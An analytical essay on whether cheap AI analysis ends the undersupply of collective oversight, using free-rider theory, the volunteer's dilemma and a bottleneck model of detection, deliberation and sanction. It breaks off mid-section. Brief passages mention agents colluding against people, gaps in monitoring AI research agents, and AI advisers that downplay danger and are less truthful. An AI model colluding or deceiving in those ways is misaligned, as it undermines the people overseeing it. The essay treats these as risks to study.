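# Whether Cheap AI Analysis Ends the Undersupply of Collective Oversight

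## What is collective oversight, and why is too little of it supplied?

Collective oversight is the work of watching, understanding and correcting powerful institutions or systems on behalf of everyone they affect. Audit offices, newspapers, legislative committees and courts all do some of it, and private citizens occasionally do too. Suppose a road contractor overcharges a city of a million people. A resident who suspected this could request the invoices, learn how engineers price asphalt, compare the terms with those in neighbouring cities and take the findings to the council. This might take weeks, while the overcharge costs each resident about twenty dollars.

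The work falls into four stages. Detection means noticing that something may be wrong, such as the city paying 50% more for a tonne of asphalt than the next city does. Interpretation means working out what happened, why, and who is responsible, since the gap could come from a bribe or from a longer drive to the quarry. Deliberation means that people with a say decide whether the matter is serious and what to do about it. Sanction means imposing a penalty, correction or halt that the contractor cannot ignore. The resident gets the twenty dollars back only if somebody carries the case through all four stages, so a budget for the inquiry that covers only the invoices and the spreadsheet understates the cost.

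### Public goods and free riders

Suppose the inquiry succeeds and the city starts to contract honestly. The city cannot limit the benefit to the resident who did the work. The neighbours who stayed at home are protected too, and one household's protection takes nothing away from another's. Economists call this a public good because it benefits people who did not contribute to it and sharing does not use it up. The modern theory dates from 1954, when the economist Paul Samuelson set out a theory of government spending on "collective consumption goods" (Pickhardt 2009, *Fifty Years after Samuelson's "The Pure Theory of Public Expenditure"*). In Samuelson's pure case, one person's consumption leaves as much for everyone else. Olson (1965), in *The Logic of Collective Action*, emphasised exclusion instead. He considered a good public if, once anyone in a group has it, nobody can feasibly withhold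 it from the rest.

The problem arises because people who don't pay can't be excluded from the benefit. Olson observed that the members of a group all want the benefit but have no common interest in paying for it, and each would prefer that the others pay the whole cost. This is the free-rider problem, and simple algebra shows how large it can get. Suppose *n* people would each gain *b* from an inquiry that costs *c*. Together they would gain *nb*, so the inquiry is worth having whenever *nb* exceeds *c*. A person acting alone weighs a private gain against the whole cost, and pays only when *b* exceeds *c*. So when *c* lies between *b* and *nb*, the inquiry is worth doing but no self-interested person will pay for it.

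Put the road inquiry at $50,000, with all four stages in the price. At $20 for each of a million residents it is worth $20 million, four hundred times its cost, and an equal split would come to five cents each. Yet a resident who bought it alone would be $49,980 out of pocket, and a resident who sent in five cents would have changed nothing, because the inquiry will go ahead or fail whatever becomes of that five cents. So no resident buys it. The price would have to fall below $20, to less than one part in 2,500 of what it was, before self-interest alone would lead a single resident to pay. (Optimists about AI are in effect betting on a fall of that kind.)

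Olson's version of the test allows for unequal stakes. A member who receives a fraction *F* of the group's total gain has reason to provide the good alone if *F* exceeds the cost divided by the total gain. With equal shares, *F* is 1/*n*, and the test reduces to *b* greater than *c*. Suppose one developer pays a hundredth of the city's taxes and would recover $200,000 of the $20 million. That developer will pay the $50,000 alone, and the rest of the city will ride free. Olson called this the "exploitation" of the great by the small. But the developer will pay for more investigation only while its hundredth of the extra benefit covers the extra cost, so it will stop when another dollar spent would still bring the city as a whole about a hundred dollars. The city therefore gets some oversight, but much less than would be worthwhile.

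David Hume thought the size of a group matters a great deal to whether its members cooperate. In a passage from the 1730s, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem*, two neighbours drain a meadow they share because each can see that the project will fail if either one shirks. A thousand neighbours fail because each looks for an excuse to "lay the whole burden on others". Olson agreed. He argued that in a large group nobody notices one missing contribution, so nobody else changes what they do because of it. A rational person therefore has no reason to contribute out of fear that everyone else would reason the same way.

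*Paradox of Group Size* (Oliver, 2014) replies that larger groups have more resources and more potential contributors, and that empirical findings often go against Olson's claim. A city of a million, for example, is more likely than a village to include someone who enjoys checking invoices. This seems right, and it explains a good deal of oversight that Olson's argument would rule out. But relying on enthusiasts has limits, because they choose the cases that interest them, and the amount at stake grows with the city's population while the time each of them has does not.

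The usual remedy is compulsion. Olson pointed out that no major state in modern history has managed to live on voluntary dues, even with patriotism and a shared culture to draw on. States tax, and a city can use the taxes to hire an auditor to carry out the inquiry. But this raises the same problem again, because somebody now has to make sure that the auditor has a budget, does the job and stays independent of the contractor. Taxpayers are badly placed to do this. Olson put them among the "forgotten groups", which have large common interests and no organisation to press them.

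Citizens can vote, but Downs argued in *Economic Theory of Political Action* (1957) that most of them do best to stay uninformed about politics, because one vote almost never decides an election. Most would still gain, he argued, if the whole electorate knew more. He called this rational ignorance, and he noted that even free information takes time to absorb.

### Police patrols and fire alarms

Voters can leave oversight to their representatives, but representatives also limit the time they spend on it. The Wilson Center's *Congressional Oversight Rules the Road Less Traveled* reports a 1993 survey of the United States Congress in which 72 per cent of members spent only a little time or almost none on oversight.

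A decade earlier, the political scientists McCubbins and Schwartz (1984) had argued in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* that such apparent neglect, including a lack of hearings, need not mean Congress has given up on oversight. They described two ways Congress can oversee the agencies that carry out its laws. In a "police patrol", Congress inspects a sample of the agencies' work without waiting for a complaint. In a "fire alarm", it sets up rules and procedures that let citizens and interest groups complain, and then waits for them to do so. In the city, an auditor who pulls every fiftieth contract each year is a police patrol, while a hotline or a formal protest procedure for firms that lost the bidding is a fire alarm. Fire alarms are less work for the legislature because other people do the looking, and an agency that expects complaints may behave well in advance.

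Oversight that relies on alarms depends on who raises them. In *Fire Alarms and Democratic Accountability*, Cameron and Gordon (2021) call these people sentinels and describe several ways they can mislead. Some are biased. Students protest when a teaching assistant marks them too low but keep quiet when the mark is too high. Clients of a public agency do the same with benefits, so the agency's superiors hear about only one kind of mistake. Other sentinels raise too many alarms. A judge whose views are far from the higher court's may dissent so often, over such small departures, that the higher court stops listening. In elections, Cameron and Gordon find, voters can learn a great deal about the incumbent from a challenger's alarm, but only if they can verify it with almost no effort. Otherwise the incumbent calls it fake and many voters ignore it.

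The road contract also shows that alarms depend on someone being affected enough to notice a harm and complain. A firm that lost the bidding might complain, and so might our developer, but if a harm costs everyone twenty dollars and nobody much more, there may be no one to raise the alarm. Diffuse harms therefore mostly need patrols, which legislators have the least reason to fund, because alarms work best when harm is concentrated.

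The free-rider problem also arises among the overseers themselves. *Multiple Principals and Oversight of Bureaucratic Policy-Making* (Gailmard 2009) presents a formal model in which two legislative overseers, such as two committees, can each spend resources auditing the same agency. What one committee learns leaks to the other, so each has a reason to leave the auditing to the other, even though both want the same thing from the agency. Members do get private rewards from oversight, such as press coverage for a crusade against waste, and for some values of the costs the committees audit as much as they jointly should. For other values they audit too little, whether they use patrols or alarms.

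His less expected result is that more effective auditing can make the free riding worse and even leave the overseers worse off overall. Suppose that each of two committees values the truth about the agency at 100, and that an audit costs 20 and succeeds 70 per cent of the time. If one committee audits, an independent audit by the other raises the chance of discovery from 70 to 91 per cent. That gain is worth 21 to the second committee, so both audit. If a better method succeeds 75 per cent of the time, a second audit would raise the chance from 75 to just under 94 per cent. That gain is worth 18.75, which is less than the audit costs, so only one committee audits. The chance of discovery falls from 91 to 75 per cent, and the committees' joint gain, net of audit costs, falls from 142 to 130. A perfect audit would raise the joint gain to 180, so better tools don't always do harm, but they can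 improve without improving oversight.

Making information easier to get can also backfire by changing how the people being watched behave. Cameron and Gordon note that if voters can easily see what a politician does but not what results from it, the politician may choose the popular action while knowing that it will fail. Voters benefit when results become easier to see, but information about results is usually harder to get than information about actions.

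### Why the question now concerns AI

All this was a settled topic in public finance and political science well before anyone connected it to AI. AI changes the cost of reading a contract or checking a ledger, and it also adds to the number of things someone should oversee.

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that people could gradually lose their collective influence over the economy, culture and the state without any AI system revolting. In their account, these institutions serve people as well as they do partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because the institutions depend on people. They suspect that we underrate this dependence because we have never seen the world without it. Firms need workers and customers. States need taxpayers, clerks and soldiers, any of whom can refuse to cooperate. States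 that live on oil revenue need less from their citizens and tend to answer to them less.

As AI systems take over the work, institutions depend less on people and so have less pressure to do what people want. One institution's drift from what people want can then worsen another's. For example, firms that grow rich by replacing their workers can spend the money lobbying against rules that would slow them down.

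The drift can continue even when each AI system does what its user asked. A purchasing system may buy well for its firm and a drafting system may draft well for its ministry, but nobody directs the systems as a whole or has the job of examining how they together affect people's say in decisions. Kulveit and colleagues therefore hold that aligning individual systems with their designers' intentions is "not sufficient". They expect that oversight boards could continue to exist formally but struggle to control the interconnected systems beneath them, and that reviewing those systems might require more AI.

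This argument reasons from incentives and historical analogy, and its conclusion can be doubted. One objection is that people with capable and obedient AI systems could ask them whether things are going wrong and what to do about it, and so would be unlikely to accept a slow loss of everything they care about. But this assumes that somebody pays for the analysis and for acting on it. Kulveit and colleagues propose, among other remedies, tracking measures such as the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems, or the share of widely consumed content that still has a human creator. Nearly everyone would get some use from such figures, but hardly anyone would find them worth compiling at private expense. Acting on them would cost even more, especially for a firm or a country whose rivals did not act. The inequality is the same as in the road contract, with *c* above *b*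 and far below *nb*, but *n* is now the population of the world.

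## How could cheap AI analysis end the shortage?

Most of the $50,000 for the road inquiry would pay for the time somebody spends on invoices and price comparisons. AI systems can now do much of this work, and the price of using them is falling fast. Optimists conclude that societies get too little oversight because oversight is expensive, and that the shortage will end when the expense does. Their argument runs as follows:

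1. Analysis makes up most of the cost of oversight.
2. AI is pushing the cost of analysis below what an inquiry is worth to a single person.
3. One good analysis serves everyone.
4. So somebody will supply it.

In this argument, only the cost *c* changes. The inquiry is still worth $20 to each resident, and residents are still as self-interested as Olson assumed. The shortage could therefore end without anyone becoming more public-spirited, and without a tax or an auditor, each of which somebody would have to watch in turn.

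### How fast the price is falling

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, has estimated how fast the price of AI is falling. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) worked out the cheapest way, at different dates, to reach a given score on each of five benchmarks. These are standard tests of AI performance, here in mathematics, science and games of skill such as chess. The price fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 model could answer PhD-level science questions with 75% accuracy for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, another OpenAI model did as well for four hundredths of a cent.

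Suppose the whole $50,000 pays for analysis and the price of analysis falls at the same rate. The inquiry then costs $3,846 after one year, $296 after two and about $22.80 after three. Even then no resident buys it, because it still costs more than $20. After four years it costs $1.75.

A benchmark price is only a stand-in for the price of an inquiry. An exam question comes with all the facts and has a known answer, while a resident with a pile of invoices can't be sure that the pile is complete or that it contains anything wrong. Roodman and Bye call benchmarks "an imperfect proxy" for what AI costs in the market. They also find that the price of a given score falls more slowly over time, at a rate of 75-fold a year when AI first reaches that score but 4.7-fold a year two years later. So if AI could already do the road inquiry two years ago, the steepest part of the fall is over. Nils Lehr,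 an early commenter on their article, added that investors are covering AI companies' losses, so part of the fall may be a subsidy to users.

Other estimates are lower. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that the price falls five- to tenfold a year, and cites earlier work that found only a 3.2-fold yearly fall on one set of competition mathematics problems. At fivefold a year, the cost of the inquiry drops below $20 in the fifth year, and at 3.2-fold, in the seventh. If the price keeps falling, a slower rate only delays the optimists' result by a few years.

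In practice, somebody would probably buy the inquiry sooner, because some people have more at stake than others. A haulage company that stood to recover $1,000 would pay for it after two years, when the price reached $296. The timing depends on the largest stake anyone has, so the $20 threshold describes the hardest case, in which a harm falls evenly on everybody.

### The volunteer's dilemma

Even when the inquiry costs $1.75, each resident would rather somebody else bought it. But free riding is no longer the best choice whatever the others do. A resident who is sure that nobody else will act does best to buy the inquiry and come out $18.25 ahead, whereas at $50,000 the same resident would lose by buying it.

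Diekmann (1985), in *Volunteer's Dilemma*, modelled this situation. In the basic version, as Peña, Heifetz and Nöldeke describe it, *n* people learn at the same moment of a task that needs at least one volunteer. Each volunteer loses *c*, and everyone gets a benefit *b* if anyone volunteers. If everyone waits, nobody gets anything. Diekmann connected this outcome to the "diffusion of responsibility" that psychologists had described, in which each bystander leaves it to the others to help.

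To see how often it happens, suppose that the residents are all alike and that each waits with probability *q*. A resident who acts is certain to gain *b* − *c*. A resident who waits gains *b* unless the other *n* − 1 residents all wait too, which happens with probability *q*<sup>*n*−1</sup>, so waiting is worth *b*(1 − *q*<sup>*n*−1</sup>) on average. If acting were worth more, everyone would act, and if waiting were worth more, everyone would wait. The residents are in equilibrium when the two are worth the same, which requires *q*<sup>*n*−1</sup> = *c*/*b*. The chance that all *n* of them wait is then

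(*c*/*b*)<sup>*n*/(*n*−1)</sup>.

With a million residents, the exponent is almost exactly 1, so the chance that nobody acts is approximately the price *c* divided by one person's stake. For a price of $1.75 and a stake of $20, that chance is about 9%. As *c* approaches zero, so does the chance that nobody acts.

| Years | Price if it falls 13-fold a year | Chance nobody acts | Price if it falls 5-fold a year | Chance nobody acts |
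|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | $22.76 | 100% | $400 | 100% |
| 4 | $1.75 | 9% | $80 | 100% |
| 5 | $0.13 | 0.7% | $16 | 80% |
| 6 | $0.01 | 0.05% | $3.20 | 16% |
| 7 | under $0.01 | under 0.01% | $0.64 | 3% |

*Let George Do It* notes that in this model the chance that nobody volunteers still rises with the size of the group. If only two residents faced the same $1.75 price, the chance that both would wait is less than 1%. But the problem is much milder than the one Olson described, because the chance of failure can never rise above *c*/*b*, however large the group. A city of a hundred million would do almost exactly as well as a city of one million.

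The residents don't become more diligent. In the city of a million, each one buys the inquiry with a probability of about 2.4 in a million, so on average two or three people buy it and everyone else benefits without paying. Duplicate purchases are wasted, but at $1.75 each this hardly matters. The same game also has a better equilibrium, in which one person buys the inquiry every time, but the residents would need some way to choose that person.

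The model assumes that everyone knows there is a task. A real city signs many contracts, and residents can't tell in advance which are padded. If one in a hundred is, looking into a contract chosen at random is worth only 20 cents to each resident on average, and nobody will pay $1.75 to do it. But if the price falls 13-fold each year, it is below 20 cents after five years, and after six the chance that nobody looks is about 5%. Making the problem a hundred times harder therefore delays the outcome the optimists predict by less than two years.

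The same reasoning answers many objections about how large or obscure the overseen institutions are, since an exponentially falling price soon offsets any fixed multiple in cost. But it doesn't apply to costs that don't fall. If bringing the findings to the council takes $25 worth of a resident's time, *c* stays above *b* even when the analysis is free.

### One good analysis for everyone

Diekmann's formula holds only if one volunteer is enough. In *From Weakest-Link to Best-Shot* (1983), the economist Jack Hirshleifer pointed out that public goods differ in how individual contributions combine. For some goods the total counts, as when people give money to a common fund. For others the smallest contribution counts. If each landowner on a low island builds a stretch of the sea wall, the water comes in at the lowest stretch, however high the others are. For what economists call best-shot goods,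 only the largest contribution counts, so one contributor who does the job well provides the full benefit to everyone. When several batteries fire at an incoming missile, for example, a single hit protects the whole city.

In effect, the third premise is that oversight is a best-shot good. This is plausible for analysis. Once one resident has worked out from the invoices that the contractor charged for asphalt it never laid, that resident can post the result for everyone to read, and a second resident who repeats the work adds only some reassurance. The premise is less plausible for later stages. If the council will reopen the contract only after 10,000 residents sign a petition, the two or three volunteers in Diekmann's equilibrium cannot get it reopened by themselves.

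Sharing also makes analysis affordable well before it costs pennies. *Design Sketches* (2025), from Forethought, a nonprofit that studies the transition to advanced AI, gives rough costs. Deciding whether a social media post needs a correction and writing one might take an AI system 1,000 tokens (the word fragments in which AI companies bill) and cost 1 to 10 cents. Checking a public figure's record of claims, predictions and promises might cost anything from a few cents to hundreds of dollars, depending on how many statements the system samples and how carefully it checks them. Flagging misleading rhetoric as a person reads would cost at least $1 an hour and perhaps hundreds. That assumes 30 pages an hour, 20 sentences a page and five calls of 1,000 tokens for each sentence, or 3 million tokens in total.

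Forethought concludes that most people couldn't afford to run the rhetoric checker on everything they read, but that it could easily be worth running on a text with many readers. A $200 check of a senator's record costs two cents per voter if 10,000 voters use it. These estimates use late-2025 prices. If prices fell at Roodman and Bye's rate, checking an hour's reading would go from $10 to less than 80 cents a year later.

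On this view, most of the benefit comes from deterrence. Senators who expect voters to see a record of their broken promises will make fewer promises they won't keep. This would help even people who never look at the record, but only if enough others look at it and believe what they see. Forethought expects adoption and trust to limit these tools more than technology or expense, and it notes that most people won't care enough to seek them out. One way around this is to build the tools into platforms that people already use.

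David Brin, a physicist and science fiction writer, made a related case in *The Transparent Society* (1998). He imagined two cities with cameras on every street. In one, only the police can see the pictures, while in the other any citizen can look through any camera, including those inside police headquarters. Brin thought that the cameras were coming anyway and that the public's best protection was to be able to watch the powerful in return. But hardly anyone in the second city would have time to watch. Cheap AI analysis would do the watching for them, though it wouldn't help people in the first city, who have no pictures to analyse.

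### Agents that organise their owners

The argument so far lowers *c* until it is less than one person's stake. Many people could instead pay for the inquiry together. The road inquiry was always a bargain at five cents a resident, but nobody could cheaply find a million people, agree terms with them and collect the money. Economists call these expenses transaction costs. Ronald Coase argued that if they were low enough, a polluter and its neighbours could settle their conflict by private agreement, without a regulator.

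In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, Krier, who works on policy at Google DeepMind but wrote the essay in a personal capacity, expects AI agents to bring transaction costs down to almost nothing. Each person would have an agent that negotiates with other people's agents based on its owner's preferences. If a factory proposed to raise its emissions, the agents of 10,000 residents could form a coalition "in a nanosecond" and name the price at which they would all accept the pollution. Legal work that now costs $10,000 might cost pennies. The public would pay for agents for people who can't afford them, as it does for public defenders. Krier also wants governments to use AI to automate their own auditing and to continuously monitor public spending and signs that an industry has captured its regulator.

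The road contract is a harder case than the factory. The factory pays residents who join the coalition, so joining is worthwhile. Honest road contracts benefit residents whether or not they join, so an agent that faithfully served a selfish owner would keep the five cents. The agents could agree that nobody pays unless everybody does. Each of the million residents would then see, like Hume's two neighbours, that the project would fail without them. But the contractor's cousin could block the inquiry by refusing to pay. If the agents settled for 900,000 contributors instead, each owner could again hope to be among the 100,000 who pay nothing.

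Cheap bargaining therefore does not solve the free-rider problem in principle. But with five cents at stake, the problem may not matter much in practice, because few owners would bother to change the setting if their agents contributed by default. Coalitions of this kind could pay for an inquiry years before its price fell to $20.

Krier doesn't think that agents can replace the state. If a delivery company's agent promises residents a fee to let its vehicles drive down their street and the company then refuses to pay, a court has to make it pay. He also relies on the state to prevent catastrophes that nobody can sensibly put a price on, such as the release of an engineered pathogen. Enforcement is harder when the government itself breaks an agreement, because no outside body can enforce a contract against it. Krier replies that public records and automated audits would make such conduct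 more politically damaging, but that depends on voters or courts acting on them.

The United Kingdom's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is funding research on a similar idea. ARIA's *Scaling Trust* (2026) sets out a plan for agents that can "mobilise, negotiate, and verify" on people's behalf. The budget is nearly £50 million, according to the funding call in Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*. The research would help oversight mainly through verification. Cryptography and secure hardware can let one party prove a claim without revealing the data behind it. A road contractor that keeps its costs secret might then prove that it charged two cities the same margin without showing either city its accounts.

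All this is at an early stage, and ARIA expects to open its testing ground for such agents only in early 2027. ARIA also warns that agents that understand cryptography could collude against people, that tools for verifying the physical world could serve surveillance, and that unequal access to agents could widen inequality. In *The Coasean Singularity?*, the economists Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) expect agents to lower the costs of searching, communicating and contracting, but also to cause congestion and help sellers obscure their prices. They regard the net effect on welfare as an open empirical question.

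### Help for the official overseers

Cheap analysis could also help without any volunteers or coalitions, because societies already pay some people to do oversight. A city auditor who reads every fiftieth contract needs the price of analysis to fall 50-fold to read all of them on the same budget. If the price falls 13-fold a year, this takes about 18 months. This route requires only that the auditor's budget shrink more slowly than the price, whether or not *c* is below anyone's private stake.

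Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* proposes that an oversight body obtain an institution's internal records and use AI systems to compare them with the institution's public claims. The systems would flag irregularities by type and severity, so people would need to read only a small part of the records. Forethought suggests this might prevent cases like the British Post Office scandal, in which an unreliable computer system called Horizon led to hundreds of wrongful prosecutions. The modest version would help existing overseers more quickly read records they can already demand. The ambitious version would give AI systems continuous access, which Forethought expects would probably require new laws that the institutions may resist.

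*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) applies similar reasoning to American federal agencies. Caputo argues that government needs experts to deal with complicated technology, but the more it relies on them, the less the courts, Congress and the public can follow what it does. While the Supreme Court was considering a technical dispute about emissions, Justice John Paul Stevens admitted that "When I get so confused, I go with the agency." The law has usually responded by requiring more procedure, such as written records and published reasons, but the procedure has itself become hard to follow. A recent change to one number, the limit on fine particles in the air, took three years and required the agency to process 700,000 comments and publish a 200-page explanation.

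Caputo wants to make agencies "scrutable", meaning that outsiders can understand the reasons for a decision and tell who is responsible for it. AI could translate technical material, identify the assumptions a conclusion depends on, and let judges query records they don't have time to read. If courts defer to agencies because understanding them takes too long, then the first premise is true of a good deal of oversight, which is limited by the time and effort that analysis takes.

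Caputo proposes new legal rules to go with the technology. An agency that used AI would keep a file on each system, covering its purpose, test results and changes over time. A large enough change to a system would count as a change to the rule it applies, and would require a new round of procedure. Courts would defer to an agency if it had audited its AI systems to a set standard, instead of deferring to its expertise as they once did. One audit can often cover many decisions made with the same system, so he expects the cost of oversight to grow more slowly than the number of decisions. This applies the third premise to courts and agencies instead of residents.

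Caputo calls scrutability a precondition of accountability rather than accountability itself. A court must understand a decision to review it, but it may still lack the power to overturn it. He thinks current AI could support his legal rules, given testing and safeguards. Using AI to check whether an agency's decisions are right is, in his view, more speculative and depends on further progress in making AI systems reliable and understandable.

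### Warnings from AI advisers

These proposals all assume that somebody decides to investigate. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a reply to Kulveit and colleagues, suggests that people might not have to, because aligned AI systems would warn them. Aligned systems reliably do what their users want and tell them the truth. The author accepts that many of the oversight problems Kulveit and colleagues describe are real, but thinks that giving everyone an AI that represents their political interests could fix them. Nobody would have to commission an inquiry into the road contract, because each resident's AI adviser would mention the twenty dollars without being asked.

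The reply also argues that a gradual loss of influence leaves people time to notice it and respond, with better AI to help than they have today. The author counts perhaps a few dozen people as best placed to respond, those who run a handful of leading states and AI companies, and argues that they can make cooperation worthwhile because they deal with one another repeatedly.

This is a good reason to doubt that everyone would lose power together, but a weaker reason to expect the public to get the oversight it needs, because those few dozen people could protect only themselves. The author concedes this, and sees a real danger that power will concentrate among owners of capital, executives and officials even if AI systems are aligned. People would also have to choose to use these advisers. In the bleakest scenario in the notes, most people come to prefer AI systems that play down the danger,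 and ignore rigorous studies showing that those systems are less truthful.

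## Which costs of oversight does AI lower, and which remain?

An AI adviser can tell a resident about the asphalt, but that doesn't get the twenty dollars back from the contractor. Somebody still has to persuade the council to take up the case and then make the contractor pay. The drop in the inquiry's cost from $50,000 to $1.75 is calculated by treating the whole $50,000 as the cost of analysis, but the optimists' first premise is only that analysis makes up most of the cost.

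### What each stage consists of

Detection mostly takes labour and data. Somebody has to obtain the invoices, put them into comparable form and read enough of them to notice that one price is out of line. AI systems can now do nearly all of this reading, but they can't read invoices that the city hasn't released. A resident who requests the records waits as long as before, and may need a court order if the contractor calls them trade secrets.

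Telling whether a road cost more because of a bribe or a longer drive to the quarry requires knowing how engineers price roads. AI can supply much of this knowledge, go through the correspondence and set out the competing explanations. But some facts aren't in any document. Somebody may have to drill into the road to measure the asphalt, and an employee who knows about a bribe may talk only to a person they trust.

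Deliberation takes up the time of people who have a vote. The council has a full agenda, must let the contractor respond, and can't decide until its members understand the case well enough to defend their votes. AI can write the briefing and may eventually do some of the arguing, but the members still have to meet and decide.

Imposing a sanction requires authority, which analysis can't provide. Even with a flawless report, a resident can't fine a city contractor or cancel its contract. The city can, but only through lawyers, notice periods and appeals. The law determines much of the time and expense involved, and sometimes increases it. Caputo describes *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), in which the United States Supreme Court moved certain civil-penalty cases from agencies' own tribunals to courts with juries. Federal agencies have meanwhile reported more than 3,600 uses of AI. Some of them may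 therefore be analysing cases faster while taking longer to impose penalties.

### The bottleneck formula

Count the original cost of an inquiry as 1. If AI makes a share *p* of that cost *k* times cheaper, the new total is

(1 − *p*) + *p*/*k*.

The total can't fall below 1 − *p*, however large *k* becomes. The same arithmetic underlies Amdahl's law in computer science, which gives the maximum speedup for a program when only part of it runs faster.

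The split between stages varies by case, so these figures are only illustrative. Suppose an inquiry costs 100 units, with 50 spent on detection, 25 on interpretation, 10 on deliberation and 15 on sanction. If AI makes detection and interpretation 100 times cheaper, *p* is 0.75, *k* is 100 and the total falls to 25.75 units. The road inquiry then costs $12,875 instead of $50,000.

Further progress in AI barely changes this. If analysis became 1,000 times cheaper, the inquiry would cost $12,538, and if analysis were free, it would cost $12,500. At the 13-fold yearly fall that Roodman and Bye estimated, the price drops to $15,385 after one year and $12,722 after two, and then almost stops falling. It can drop below a resident's $20 stake only if deliberation and sanction together cost less than $20, or 0.04% of the original bill, which means analysis would have to account for practically all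 of that bill.

A 74% saving is still valuable to anyone who was already paying for oversight. A city auditor could complete nearly four inquiries for what one used to cost, provided the auditor is allowed to move money from reading invoices to lawyers.

### More findings to act on

Cheap detection also finds more. An auditor who reads every contract, instead of one in fifty, might turn up ten padded contracts where the old method turned up one. If each needs its own hearing and its own penalty, the bill grows tenfold:

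| Stage | Before AI, one finding | With AI, one finding | With AI, ten findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 50 | 0.5 | 5 |
| Interpretation | 25 | 0.25 | 2.5 |
| Deliberation | 10 | 10 | 100 |
| Sanction | 15 | 15 | 150 |
| Total | 100 | 25.75 | 257.5 |

This is the load effect, in which cheaper analysis creates more work for the stages that haven't become cheaper. Four findings are enough to raise the total above the original 100.

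The larger bill may be well worth paying. If every padded contract costs the city as much as the first, acting on all ten costs $128,750 and is worth $200 million to the residents. But budgets don't automatically grow with the value of the work. An auditor with 100 units to spend as needed can finish three of the ten cases. If the council and the courts have their own budgets, with staff for one case a year, the city finishes only one. It can at least choose the worst of the ten, which is better than taking whichever case comes up.

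Assuming ten full proceedings is also pessimistic. If one contractor padded all ten contracts, the city could cover them in a single hearing, and good interpretation will remove false alarms before they reach the council.

Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, describe a similar problem inside AI companies, which increasingly use AI to do their own research. They define the oversight gap as the difference between how much oversight the research needs and how much it gets. AI could narrow this gap, for example because a company can monitor AI agents continuously, which human staff would not accept. It could also widen the gap, because automated researchers produce more experiments, code and decisions to review. Even a company with excellent monitoring tools may still skip the review to save time or money. Chan and colleagues propose ways to measure all this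 because little data exists yet. Fields in which finding problems already takes little time or money offer a more direct test.

### Weak links

*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, by Aghion, Jones and Jones, studies the same problem for the economy as a whole. It models production as a set of tasks that are all needed, so the "weak links" limit total output. The paper builds on the economist William Baumol's observation that sectors with fast-rising productivity often shrink as a share of the economy, while slow-improving ones take up more of it. Growth then depends on what is "essential and yet hard to improve". In the road inquiry, similarly, deliberation and sanction rise from 25% of the total cost to 97%.

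Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, calculate how much an economy would gain if machines became infinitely productive at some of its tasks. If those tasks account for a share *s* of total cost, and the output of every other task stays the same, total output is multiplied by

(1/(1 − *s*))<sup>*σ*/(1−*σ*)</sup>.

Here *σ* is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. When *σ* is zero, no substitution is possible, and infinite productivity in some tasks adds nothing to output. As *σ* approaches 1, the gain grows without limit. Jones and Tonetti mainly use a value of 0.3. At that value, infinitely productive software would raise output by less than 1%, because software makes up only about 2% of the American economy. Infinite productivity in all cognitive labour, which they put at a third of the economy,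 would raise output by less than a fifth.

If analysis makes up three-quarters of the cost of oversight and *σ* is 0.3, Jones and Tonetti's formula predicts that free and unlimited analysis would raise the amount of oversight by 81%. This formula fits a society whose courts have a fixed number of judges. The bottleneck formula gives a fourfold increase because it assumes the auditor can move the savings into legal work. The right *σ* for oversight may well be lower than 0.3, since a thousand more audit reports can't replace one verdict. At 0.1, the gain under Jones and Tonetti's formula is only 17%.

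This view has some historical support. In a passage quoted in Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), Jones notes that a desktop computer has roughly 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s, yet its owner isn't 100 million times more productive. American income per person kept growing at about 2% a year over that period. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) also cites radiologists. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton advised people to stop training radiologists, but there are now more of them, on higher pay, because they do more than read scans. Prosecutors and judges could be in the same position. If so, the 25 units for deliberation and sanction will rise as findings multiply.

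Jones adds that weak links may make risks arrive sooner even as they delay benefits, because damage to one link can disable the whole chain. He has hackers in mind, but the point also applies to a contractor that can no longer hide its invoices, which can spend the money on lawyers and delay the penalty for years.

### The second-order free-rider problem

Once someone has published proof of the overcharge, every resident gains if the city punishes the contractor, but none gains enough to pay for the punishment. Punishing wrongdoers is itself a public good, so people also leave that to others, which is known as the second-order free-rider problem. In the road case, deliberation and sanction cost $12,500, and each resident's stake is $20. Neither figure includes the cost of detection, so making detection cheaper doesn't reduce this problem.

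Communities usually respond to free-riding by setting up courts and a police force. But as Hilbe (2014) points out, these are costly and shared, so people can free-ride on them too, just as they do on the goods they protect. A common system of punishment supported by voluntary contributions, which the sociologist Toshio Yamagishi studied in 1986, has the same problem.

People often do better than this reasoning predicts. In *Collective Action and the Second-Order Free-Rider Problem*, Heckathorn (1989) found that cooperation in enforcing a rule is surprisingly robust compared with cooperation in following it. He concluded that hypocrisy can help collective action get started. For example, a resident who cheats on taxes may still help by demanding that the city fine the contractor.

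Norms can also help. The Turkana of Kenya rely on informal punishment by peers to keep people taking part in dangerous warfare with other groups. In *How the Second-Order Free Rider Problem Is Solved in a Small-Scale Society*, Mathew (2017) gave Turkana subjects short hypothetical cases and found that they wanted to punish both people who failed to do their share of the punishing and people who punished irresponsibly. This works best where everyone knows who stayed at home, which is not the case in a city of a million people.

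The experiment closest to collective oversight is more encouraging for the optimists. Kamei, Putterman and Tyran (2019), in *Civic Engagement as a Second-Order Public Good*, put 480 subjects into groups of 24. Before each round, subjects could solve consumer puzzles for private income or give up that income to solve political puzzles, which stood for civic work such as following the news and voting. Each political puzzle cost its solver 10 points in one version and 22 in another. If the group solved enough of them, fines took effect that made it worthwhile for everyone to fund public goods, and each member could expect to gain about 158 points.

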